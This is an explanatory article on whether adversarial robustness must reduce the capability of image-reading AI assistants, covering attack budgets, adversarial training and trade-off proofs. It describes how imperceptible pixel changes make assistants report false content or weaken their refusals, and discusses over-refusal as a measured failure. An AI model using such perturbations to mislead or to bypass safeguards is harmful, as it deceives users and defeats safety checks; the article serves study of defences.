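# Does Adversarial Robustness Unavoidably Cost Multimodal Assistants Capability?

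## What do robustness and capability mean for an assistant that reads images?

A multimodal assistant is an AI system that accepts pictures along with text and replies in text. People use such assistants to read receipts, describe photographs, interpret charts and operate software from screenshots. An attacker can make the assistant report things that are not in a picture by changing the pixels very slightly, in a pattern computed for the purpose, while a person notices nothing odd. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep answering correctly despite such changes.

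Most known ways of making an assistant more robust also make it somewhat worse on ordinary pictures. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable, and they disagree partly about what "robustness" and "capability" mean.

### From pixels to words

Much of the work on robust assistants builds on a design that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced under the name LLaVA. It has three parts. An image encoder, here CLIP (a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions), cuts the image X into patches and turns them into a grid of vectors Z. A projection matrix W converts each vector to the length of the vectors that stand for words inside the language model:

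H = W · Z, where Z = g(X) and g is the encoder

The language model then generates a reply from H and the text of the user's question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the more recent Qwen2.5-VL similarly, with the patch vectors entering the language model's context like any other token.

LLaVA-1.5, the next version, takes 336-by-336-pixel images and replaces the single matrix with a small two-layer network, according to the summary in *VIB-Probe* (2026). Dividing the image into 14-by-14-pixel patches gives a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, each patch becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, which the projection converts to a vector of 5,120 numbers.

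Liu and colleagues trained the original in two stages. They first trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained W and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and replies. The encoder stayed fixed throughout, so all the image information the language model receives comes through a component trained beforehand. This is why many defences replace the encoder with a more robust one and leave the rest of the assistant unchanged.

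Later systems keep this layout but differ in the details. *Youtu-VL* (2026) takes images at their native resolution and merges each 2 by 2 block of patch vectors before projection. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) notes that most current models also train the encoder and language model together, but it joins a 400-million-parameter encoder to a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model by training a projector of only 50 million parameters.

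When a printed page is shrunk to 336 pixels, its lower-case letters are about two pixels high, too small for any assistant to read, with or without an adversarial defence. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on reading illegible text, variable-resolution input is supposed to preserve the fine text that fixed resizing destroys. Yet Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran their main experiments on LLaVA-1.5, which uses fixed resizing. Results from that model may understate how much a defence harms the reading of small print, because the model could read less of it to begin with.

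Text gives an attacker less room than pixels do. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can swap one token for another but cannot change it by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel value. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 such values, and because the path from pixels to reply is differentiable, an attacker can use calculus to work out which way to nudge each one. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the text attacks of the time often missed harmful inputs known to exist, whereas image attacks succeeded every time on the open models they tried. Research has focused on the easier target, and 58 of the 65 studies tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) involve images or video.

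### Budgets and attacks

A digital image usually stores the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps how far an attacker may move any of these numbers. With ε = 8/255, the cap is 8 steps, about 3% of the brightness range, so a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every pixel at once. Other limits exist, such as one that allows any change to a few pixels, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which limit it assumes.

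Let x be the image, p the user's question, y the right answer and θ the model's parameters. The loss L is a number that grows as the model assigns lower probability to the words of y. Malik and colleagues write the attack as a search for the change δ that makes the loss as large as the budget permits:

δ* = arg max L(θ; x + δ, p, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ means the largest change to any single pixel value. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. Attackers approximate it by climbing the loss in many small steps and trimming the result back to the budget after each one, so every measured robustness score is an upper estimate: a better search may find something worse. The gap can be large. With an encoder called FARE, which its developers hardened against attack, Malik and colleagues measured an average caption score of 39 at 8/255 under one standard attack and 13 under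 a more thorough one at the same budget. (The scale rates agreement with captions that people wrote; the undefended assistant gets about 100 on untouched images.)

An attacker who only wants a wrong answer maximises the loss on the right one, while an attacker who wants a specific answer minimises the loss on that answer. Other attackers look for changes to the image that make the assistant more likely to produce material it would normally refuse to give. Jain and colleagues class 20 of their 65 studies as attacks on correctness and 21 as attacks on safety.

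The pixel budget is poorly suited to images that weaken refusals. Users attacking their own assistant have no reason to hide the change to an image, so the change need not be small. There is also no single right answer to score responses against. *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, argues more generally that robustness in general-purpose systems is harder to define and evaluate than resistance to small perturbations. Still, preventing wrong answers and preventing harmful responses are overlapping problems. In Malik and colleagues' tests, assistants built to resist wrong answers also produced much less toxic text in response to altered images, without any training for that purpose.

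### Adversarial training

The most studied defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that researchers still use:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ; x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to each training image that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. The cycle then repeats against the updated model. For an assistant, Malik and colleagues keep the formula and add the user's question to the loss. They use three attack steps per example at a budget of 4/255, and they get the best robustness when they start with an already robust encoder and train only the projection and the language model.

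The formula has no separate term for ordinary inputs. The untouched image is only one of the allowed changes (δ = 0), so training will increase the loss on it if that lowers the worst-case loss. Some variants make it possible to adjust the balance between the two. TRADES weighs natural accuracy against robustness near the decision boundary, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026). Changing ε during training also adjusts the balance.

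### What counts as a cost

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unmodified inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy when an attacker may change each input within a stated limit. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged, but it can be far lower. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that attacks often reduce models with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing.

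Because defences have dials, each one traces a curve of clean against robust accuracy. The figures in this table are invented.

| System | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80 | 2 |
| Defence A, low setting | 78 | 20 |
| Defence A, middle setting | 74 | 38 |
| Defence A, high setting | 66 | 45 |
| Defence B, low setting | 76 | 38 |
| Defence B, high setting | 71 | 45 |

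A loss of clean accuracy means very little unless it is reported with the protection gained. A developer could truthfully advertise that A loses 2 points while B loses 9, but the 2-point figure comes from A's low setting, which protects very little. At both levels of robust accuracy where the two can be compared, B keeps more clean accuracy.

Real curves have this shape. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with budgets from 0 to 8/255. As the training budget rose, clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 84.1% and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 0 to 43.1%. Each point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of clean accuracy at higher budgets. Going from 0 to 1/255, the network lost 2 points of clean accuracy and gained 20.5 points of robust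 accuracy. Going from 4/255 to 8/255, it lost 4.4 points and gained 6.5.

Their own method does better, but its summary row combines results from two settings of a switch for expected attack strength: 93.9% clean accuracy from one and 45.2% robust accuracy from the other. With the switch set for strong attacks, the network scores 87.4% clean and 45.2% robust. Setting it for no attack raises clean accuracy to 93.9% but lowers robust accuracy at 8/255 to 11.7%. A deployed assistant would not normally have the information needed to choose the right setting.

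The Pareto frontier consists of the settings that no other setting beats on both accuracy and robustness. Its shape depends on the task. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found gentle frontiers on CIFAR-10 and steeper ones on bird species and dog breeds, where robustness dropped sharply as accuracy rose through its last 10 points or so. This might mean that robustness is harder to keep when a task requires fine distinctions. But the frontier was also steep on Caltech256, a general collection of objects, so the evidence is only suggestive.

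The capability cost of a defence is the clean performance of the best comparable undefended system minus that of the defended one, so it depends on which systems count as comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the gap for 186 robust image classifiers against several reference points. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes, the robust models trailed the best undefended model by 17.9 points on average, the median undefended model by 9.5, and an undefended model of the same architecture by 8.5. The best available system is the relevant comparison for someone choosing a product, but isolating the effect of the defence requires matching architecture, training data and image resolution. For this reason, Malik and colleagues took two robust encoders that their developers had hardened at 224 pixels and retrained them at 336, the resolution of the undefended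 encoder. An unmatched comparison can also hide a capability cost, since a robust encoder with ten times the training data may match an older undefended one and still perform worse than an undefended encoder given the same data.

### Three senses of "unavoidable"

Some tasks force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. If a page has letters 6 brightness steps darker than the paper, an attacker with a budget of 8/255, who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps, can erase them. An assistant that gives the same answer to every image within that budget must therefore answer alike for the printed page and a blank one, and it will be wrong about one of them even with no attacker present. More data or computing power cannot fix this. Mądry and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which a budget above half the brightness range lets the attacker turn any image uniformly grey. The proofs of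 a trade-off matter in practice only to the extent that real tasks resemble the page with faint letters.

Adversarial training can reduce a model's capability when the model is too small or has too little data. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn to classify handwritten digits well with normal training gave every image the same class under adversarial training. The larger the network, the better it fitted the altered images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reviews earlier work that used extra unlabelled images to improve the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Anyone with a fixed training budget faces this kind of loss, but it should shrink with scale.

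The trade-off between robustness and capability holds only for present methods. With its switch set for strong attacks, Hou and Liu's network beats plain adversarial training at 8/255 by 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.1 points of robust accuracy. It uses the same training images and has only 4.6% more parameters, so most of the difference must have come from how the plain version was trained.

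Writers easily switch between these senses. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls the trade-off in adversarial training "inherent", then cites theoretical work that gives reasons to doubt that robustness must reduce accuracy, and tries to raise both scores. These positions are compatible if "inherent" describes the training method and the doubts are about the task.

### Failing to see and declining to answer

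An assistant can also become less useful even if it perceives images as well as before. Suppose a user photographs a medicine label and asks for the dose. If a hardened encoder has blurred the small print, the assistant may report 50 milligrams when the label lists 5. If a safeguard is oversensitive, the assistant reads the label correctly but refuses to discuss medicines. A benchmark counts both as failures, but only the first is a loss of perception. The second is over-refusal, which a better encoder will not fix.

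Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) includes requests to describe pictures of harmless written instructions, such as how to make a cake. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) pairs harmless questions with different kinds of image. Nine of ten models refused fewer than 7% of the questions with no image and fewer than 26% with a harmful image. Some of the refusals with harmful images may not be over-refusals, because a question that is harmless on its own can be harmful when asked about a harmful image.

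Declining to answer can also be correct. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tests models on questions that the image cannot settle, including questions with false premises. This complicates the scoring of defences. If the encoder loses the small print on a label, a well-behaved assistant will reply that it cannot read the label. Scoring by wording would count that reply as a refusal, even though it was caused by a loss of perception.

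## Can it be proved that robustness must cost accuracy?

It can be proved for some tasks. The page with faint letters is a simple case, because the attacker can erase everything that distinguishes one answer from the other. A conflict can also arise when the attacker leaves a good clue untouched. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) for an artificial task where every classifier that does very well on ordinary inputs must do badly under attack, no matter how much data it learned from.

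### One strong clue and many weak ones

The classifier must recover a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from a list of numbers called features. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is a random number from a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches y only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the 0.03 shift towards y but makes the random error a hundred times smaller, so the sign of the average matches y 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that relies on the strong feature, which matches y 95% of the time.

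An attacker who can move every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is +1 or −1. But the attacker can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the average of the weak features then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

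No other way of combining the features avoids this tradeoff. Suppose a classifier has 99% clean accuracy on 1,000 ordinary inputs. In 50 of them, the strong feature is wrong and so conflicts with the weak ones. The classifier makes at most 10 errors in all, so it follows the strong feature in at most 10 of these 50 conflicts, or one in five. Under attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The strong feature is right for 950 of the 1,000 inputs, and each of those now looks like a conflict. These conflicts are indistinguishable from the ordinary ones, so the classifier again follows the strong feature at most one time in five. It therefore gets at most 190 of the 1,000 inputs right, a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

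This count leaves out the 50 attacked inputs on which both clues are wrong, but the algebra covers them. Let a be how often the classifier goes against both clues when they agree, and b how often it follows the strong feature when they conflict. Then:

clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)·a + p·b

Since p is at least one half, robust accuracy is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. When p = 0.95, this factor is 19, so robust accuracy is at most 19% if the clean error is 1%, 76% if it is 4%, and 95% if it is 5%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this last limit.

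Tsipras and colleagues also showed that, under mild conditions on p and η, a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way gets above 99% clean accuracy but below 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it drops the weak features and scores p on both, which is the correct response to the attacker in this task even though it lowers clean accuracy.

The result depends on two assumptions. The strong feature must sometimes be wrong, because with p = 1 a classifier could rely on it alone and be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The weak features must also each be faint enough for a perturbation within the budget to reverse them. The proof doesn't show whether photographs or documents meet these assumptions. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that they might. They note that people score below models on some image benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people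 ignore.

### Mistakes and near misses

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary, the line where its answer changes, while staying within the budget. In the task above, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 5% natural error and no boundary error, while one that averages the weak features has 0.1% natural error and 99.7% boundary error.

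Their example is a line from 0 to 1 cut into stripes of width ε. The correct answer alternates between positive and negative from one stripe to the next. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other answer, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. That is the lowest error possible under attack, but it is no better than guessing when there is no attack.

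Unlike the stripes, the equation doesn't show a real conflict, because it holds for every classifier on every task, including tasks where both errors can be zero. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) make this point in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, and add that the experiments of the time did not establish a fundamental trade-off either. They study classifiers that add random noise to the image before answering, and prove a limit on how much error an attacker can add. Limiting this boundary error doesn't guarantee good clean accuracy, since a classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary error. On CIFAR-10, their noisy networks reached about 82% clean accuracy, with a guaranteed 45% accuracy under one kind of attack.

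The decomposition has been more useful for designing defences: Zhang and colleagues built TRADES on it.

### How close is too close

A more general condition does not depend on the task. Suppose two images have different right answers and differ by no more than 2ε at any pixel. An attacker with budget ε can turn either one into the image halfway between them. A classifier can give only one answer for that halfway image, so it cannot be right about both originals under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turned this observation into an exact limit for tasks with two classes.

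To calculate this limit, take equal numbers of images from two classes and link every two images from different classes that lie within 2ε of each other. Then find the largest set of links in which no image appears twice. If these links pair off a tenth of the images in each class, every classifier has a robust error of at least 5%, because it must fail on at least one image in each pair. Bhagoji and colleagues also proved that some classifier reaches the limit. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives similar bounds, which depend on how the classes lie relative to each other and apply even to a classifier that makes no ordinary errors. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to more than two classes and to the loss functions that developers use in training,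 such as cross-entropy.

These are limits on robust accuracy. Whether clean accuracy suffers too depends on how close the images are:

- If two images differ by more than ε but no more than 2ε, a classifier can still answer both correctly when nobody has tampered with them. It just has to leave one of them unprotected. If it must give a stable answer around both, it will answer both alike and be wrong about one even without an attacker.
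- If they differ by no more than ε, like the page with faint letters and the blank page, protecting one means getting the other wrong, attacker or no attacker.

The attacker in the task with weak features works at the closer range. Each weak feature's means for the two labels are 2η apart, so a budget of 2η lets the attacker imitate the other label completely. With a budget of only η, the attacker could still move both means to zero, which would make the weak features useless under attack and cap robust accuracy at 95%. The 19% result, however, relies on complete imitation.

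Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case where both classes are bell curves. Their formula gives the tradeoff even without a strong feature that is sometimes flipped. Suppose the average of one feature is shifted towards the label by 1.5 and the averages of a hundred others by 0.3 each, all with variance 1. The best ordinary classifier uses every feature and has 99.96% clean accuracy. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.3 can erase the signal in the hundred weaker ones, which cuts this classifier's accuracy to about 70%. The best classifier under attack uses only the strong feature. It has 88.5% robust accuracy and 93.3% clean accuracy, nearly 7 points below the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy. The loss occurs because the attacker's limit has a different shape from the spread of the data. If the shapes matched, the same classifier would be best at every attack budget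 and there would be no tradeoff.

### Are real images far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved the converse. If images from different classes always differ by at least 2r, some classifier is perfectly accurate even against an attacker with budget r. It picks the class that contains the closest possible image. Moving an image by r leaves it within r of its own class, while every other class is still at least r away, so the answer survives. (At exactly r there may be a tie.)

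They then measured the distance from each training image in four standard datasets to the nearest training image with a different label, and compared the smallest of these distances with the usual budget. Distances here are fractions of the brightness range.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Separation needed | Smallest separation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
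| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animal photographs) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. Yang and colleagues concluded that training methods cause the trade-off in image classification and that it is not intrinsic. The bell curves of Tsipras and colleagues do not meet the separation condition because they extend without limit in both directions and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

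There is good evidence that overlap does not explain the losses on these benchmarks. Bhagoji and colleagues found something similar when they compared adversarially trained networks with the best possible classifier for pairs of classes. On CIFAR-10, training stopped working at perturbation budgets far below those needed to make the images indistinguishable.

But the existence proof assumes a classifier that knows every possible image in each class. A real classifier has to learn from examples, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a perfectly robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn, even when perfect clean accuracy is easy to achieve. Limits on data and model size can therefore reduce accuracy even when the classes are far enough apart for a robust and accurate classifier to exist. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only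 samples, so some images from different classes may lie closer together than any such pair in the dataset.

For an assistant, I would give more weight to a different problem with the table, which is that object photographs are an easy case.

Photographs of a dog and a cat nearly always differ strongly at some pixel, but two invoices may differ only in a decimal point. A benchmark of animal photographs contains no pairs like those invoices.

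### Faint marks and thin lines

With the common budget of 8/255, the overlap condition applies to any two images that differ by at most 16 brightness steps at every pixel. Black print on white paper has a contrast of about 255 steps. An attacker who lightens the ink by 8 steps and darkens the paper by 8 still leaves a contrast of about 239, so the geometry does not prevent an assistant from reading the page under attack.

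A faint lesion on a medical scan may be vulnerable to attack. Suppose it is 12 steps brighter than the tissue around it. An attacker can darken the lesion by 6 steps, or brighten the same area of a healthy scan by 6, and produce the same image. No system can then be right about both patients under attack. The risk depends on the lesion's contrast rather than its size, because this kind of budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once.

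Small marks can lose too much contrast when software shrinks an image. If a scanned page is 4,000 pixels wide and has a black line one pixel thick, shrinking the page to 224 pixels wide averages about 18 original pixels into each new one across the width. The line then fills about 1/18 of its new pixel, and its contrast falls from 255 steps to about 14, which is below the limit of 16. A dot loses even more contrast because shrinking averages it with its surroundings in both directions. The table shows the contrast that remains in the best case, when the mark falls entirely inside one new pixel.

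| Black mark on a white page 4,000 pixels wide | Full size | 1,000 pixels | 336 pixels | 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line one pixel thick | 255 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Dot of 3 by 3 pixels | 255 | 143.4 | 16.2 | 7.2 |

Suppose the dot is a decimal point and the attacker can alter the shrunken image by up to 8 steps. At 224 pixels, the pages with and without the dot are 7.2 steps apart, so an assistant that reliably reads "4.50" under attack must also read "4.50" on an untouched page that says "450". The pages with and without the line are 14.3 steps apart, so the assistant could read both correctly when they are untouched, but could do so reliably under attack for only one of them. At 336 pixels the limit no longer applies to either mark, though the dot only narrowly avoids it. Halving the attacker's budget to 4 steps (4/255) removes the limit for the line at 224 pixels, but not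 for the dot.

So the loss depends on resolution as well as on the task. The two original pages are as far apart as black and white, so a system that read them at full size would not face this limit. Once the input is fixed at 224 pixels, training cannot remove the limit. These calculations show what is possible, but they don't measure how much text-reading ability assistants with robust encoders actually lose.

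The condition also has to apply often enough to reduce accuracy noticeably. If one question in a thousand depends on a mark this faint, the forced loss of accuracy is at most a tenth of a percentage point, too small to show up on a general benchmark. Such questions could be much more common for someone who uses an assistant to check invoices.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Defences are meant to make a model ignore small changes, on the assumption that these never alter the right answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when that assumption fails. It looked for small changes that alter the right answer but not the model's answer, whereas an ordinary adversarial example changes only the model's answer.

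Tramèr and colleagues start from the fact that pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Replacing a small object in a photograph can change the pixels less, in total, than a visible but harmless shift in lighting. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its right answer. A model that resists changes only up to ε* may still be fooled by larger changes that leave the right answer the same, while a model that resists changes beyond ε* will miss some that alter it. A measure of distance that always matched human judgement would solve this, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the original task.

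They tested the idea on MNIST, the only image task for which strongly robust models existed. One of the researchers edited 50 handwritten digits to look like different digits, changing each pixel by no more than 0.4 of the brightness range. Forty people then labelled a mixture of edited and ordinary digits. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

The researchers gave the same images to a model with a mathematical guarantee. Its developers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 would alter its correct answer. Because the guarantee held, the model kept giving the old answer after the digit had changed, and it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited images. On 100 images that a program had altered, many of which people still read as the original digit, it matched the original label 96% of the time and people's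 judgement 63% of the time.

Other robust models had the same weakness. On images where the program's changes of up to 0.4 had altered the digit people saw, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time and an adversarially trained one 16%. Agreement fell as the training budget rose, and even models trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

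None of this showed in clean accuracy, which was 99% for every model compared. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the dataset. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so crude properties can predict the answer. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good predictor of whether a digit is an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect it. A model that relies on such properties can resist attacks and score well on the standard test while ignoring the strokes that define the digit. Similarly, a document reader could in principle learn that prices usually have a decimal point and supply one whether or not it is there.

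The experiment is an extreme case, because a change of 0.4 is about 102 brightness steps, nearly 13 times the budget of 8/255, and digits are much simpler than photographs. There is less evidence at smaller budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a pattern of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. In ordinary photographs at 8/255, most objects should still look like what they are. The conflict is likely to appear first in small or faint details.

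### A proposed law for robots

The results so far concern classifiers. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, presents an inequality for vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movement. The inequality is valid, but it does not prove Tai's claim that capability and robustness must compete for a fixed budget.

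The theorem uses mutual information, written I(U; V), which measures how much knowing U reduces uncertainty about V. It cannot exceed the entropy H of either one, which is the total uncertainty about it. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Let A* be the action an expert would take, A the model's action on the clean image X, and Ã its action on the attacked image X̃ = X + δ. Tai defines:

capability = I(A*; A)

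robustness = I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)

The subtracted term is there to deny credit to a model that merely copies the attacker's change into its actions. The theorem is:

capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

The theorem follows from adding three inequalities. Capability cannot exceed H(A*), because nothing can provide more information about the expert's action than that action contains. I(A; Ã) cannot exceed I(X; X̃), because the model computes both actions from the images and processing cannot create information. Subtracting I(A; δ), which is never negative, cannot increase robustness.

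The theorem adds an upper limit on capability to a separate upper limit on robustness. No step in the proof connects the two, so the combined limit doesn't show that increasing one must reduce the other. Similarly, if a building allows 10 people on one floor and 200 on another, the total limit is 210, but filling one floor doesn't reduce the number allowed on the other.

In Tai's figures for OpenVLA, an open robot model, H(A*) is about 26 nats on a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, and the estimate for I(X; X̃) is about 5,000 nats at a budget of 4/255. A perfect model, which always took the expert's action and never changed it under attack, would have a capability of 26 nats and a robustness of at most 26. The total of at most 52 is far below the limit of about 5,026, so the theorem permits a model with no trade-off.

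One of Tai's examples points to the same conclusion. To show that the two sides of the inequality can be equal, Tai describes a model that outputs its input, facing noise that does not depend on the image. This model reaches both ceilings at once, and the two sides are equal because nothing had to be given up.

Tai acknowledges that the general limit is loose by thousands of nats and describes it as a ceiling guarantee. One argument for the limit is that it depends only on the task and the attack, so it covers every model design. Another is that it has a tighter version for models that share a fixed image encoder, which uses the information that survives in the encoder's output instead of in the pixels. At 8/255, this tighter limit is between 86 and 142 nats, depending on the set of tasks, and OpenVLA's measured capability of about 7.5 nats is 5–9% of it. Tai argues that at this level the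 limit begins to constrain what a model can achieve.

The perfect model needs only about 52 nats, so it still fits, even in the tightest case Tai reports, at 16/255, where the limit is about 64. But these limits are upper estimates, and the true values could be lower. For one set of tasks at 8/255, Tai estimates that between 4.6 and 87 nats of information survive in the encoder. If the true figure were below 26, no model using that encoder could be perfectly robust, though it could still be fully capable on clean images.

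Tai also reports no violations in 308 tests on simulated and real models. Since the inequality follows from the definitions, a violation could only have meant an error in the estimates. The tests do not show that models trade one quantity for the other. When Tai adversarially fine-tuned OpenVLA, measured robustness at 8/255 fell from 1.37 to 0.16 nats, while the listed capability stayed at 7.54. The robustness measure is part of the difficulty. A robot that swapped left and right turns only when attacked would score as highly robust, because its clean actions could still be inferred from its attacked ones.

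The encoder measurements may also help to identify which part of a system a defence acts on, because compressing the images shifted the encoder's limit by 41 to 101 nats, whereas fine-tuning the language model moved it by less than 9%. Tai summarises earlier work in which adversarial fine-tuning recovered 10–50% of the robustness that robot models had lost but reduced clean accuracy by 5–15%. A proof that some of that drop in accuracy is unavoidable would have to identify situations that call for different actions but that an attacker can make look alike within its budget.

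## Why do trained image classifiers lose accuracy, and does scale close the gap?

Yang and colleagues found that the classes in the standard photograph datasets are far enough apart, across both training and test images, for a classifier to be both accurate and robust in principle. Yet in their experiments, adversarial training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by about 10 points. Overlap between the classes cannot explain this loss, so the cause must lie in the amount of data, the networks or the training methods.

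### A robust classifier that training does not find

The ideal classifier in their proof picks the class with the closest possible image. It is robust because the distances it compares change slowly as the image changes. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Yang and colleagues estimated it around test images and got an average of 426 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and between 13 and 28 for networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES. Robust training therefore does make networks smoother, but the networks have trouble with new images, as these CIFAR-10 accuracies (in %) show.

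| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Attacked, training images | Attacked, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 99.8 | 83.5 | 93.5 | 43.5 |
| TRADES | 98.9 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

An adversarially trained classifier comes close to the ideal classifier on its training images, but on new images it loses half of its robustness and a sixth of its clean accuracy. All three networks have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, so unequal data cannot explain the 10-point drop. Adversarial training did use more computing power, because it also runs an attack at every step. The size of the drop depends on the dataset. There was no drop on handwritten digits, and the drop was 3 points on animal photographs from ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was much smaller (0.005).

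Yang and colleagues then tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. On images of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of one version of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An undefended network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy between the defended and undefended networks fell from 4 points to about 2.6. On CIFAR-10, dropout added less than 1 point of clean accuracy.

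*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points to one reason learning from examples can fail even when classes are far apart. An image may be far from every other class but even farther from the other images in its own class. For example, a white cat on snow may be closer pixel by pixel to a white dog on snow than to any cat in the training set. A classifier that copies the label of the closest training image will then get the cat wrong, even without an attacker.

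### Too few examples

Robustness can take far more data to learn than accuracy does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a list of d numbers:

x = y·θ + σ·noise

Here θ is an unknown list of d averages, each about 1 in size. The noise level σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, so in a long list the noise in each number is much larger than the average.

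One labelled example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies each number in it by the matching number in the example, adds up the products and uses the sign of the total. The noise in the example is independent of the noise in the new input, so most of the errors cancel, while the small contributions from θ add up to about d.

An attacker can stop the errors from cancelling. The rule is mostly noise, and the attacker pushes each number by ε in the direction that hurts accuracy, which depends on the rule's weight for that number. These pushes add up to roughly ε·σ·d, which outgrows the signal as d increases. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the rule by a factor of √n, and the signal is again larger than the pushes once n reaches about a constant times ε²·√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that this number is nearly the minimum, because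 with fewer than about ε²·√d / log d examples, no learning method does noticeably better than a coin toss under attack.

The gap therefore grows with the square root of the dimension. That square root is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, and about 582 for a colour image of 336 by 336 pixels. If photographs behaved like this task, the larger image would need about ten times as many examples for the same robustness.

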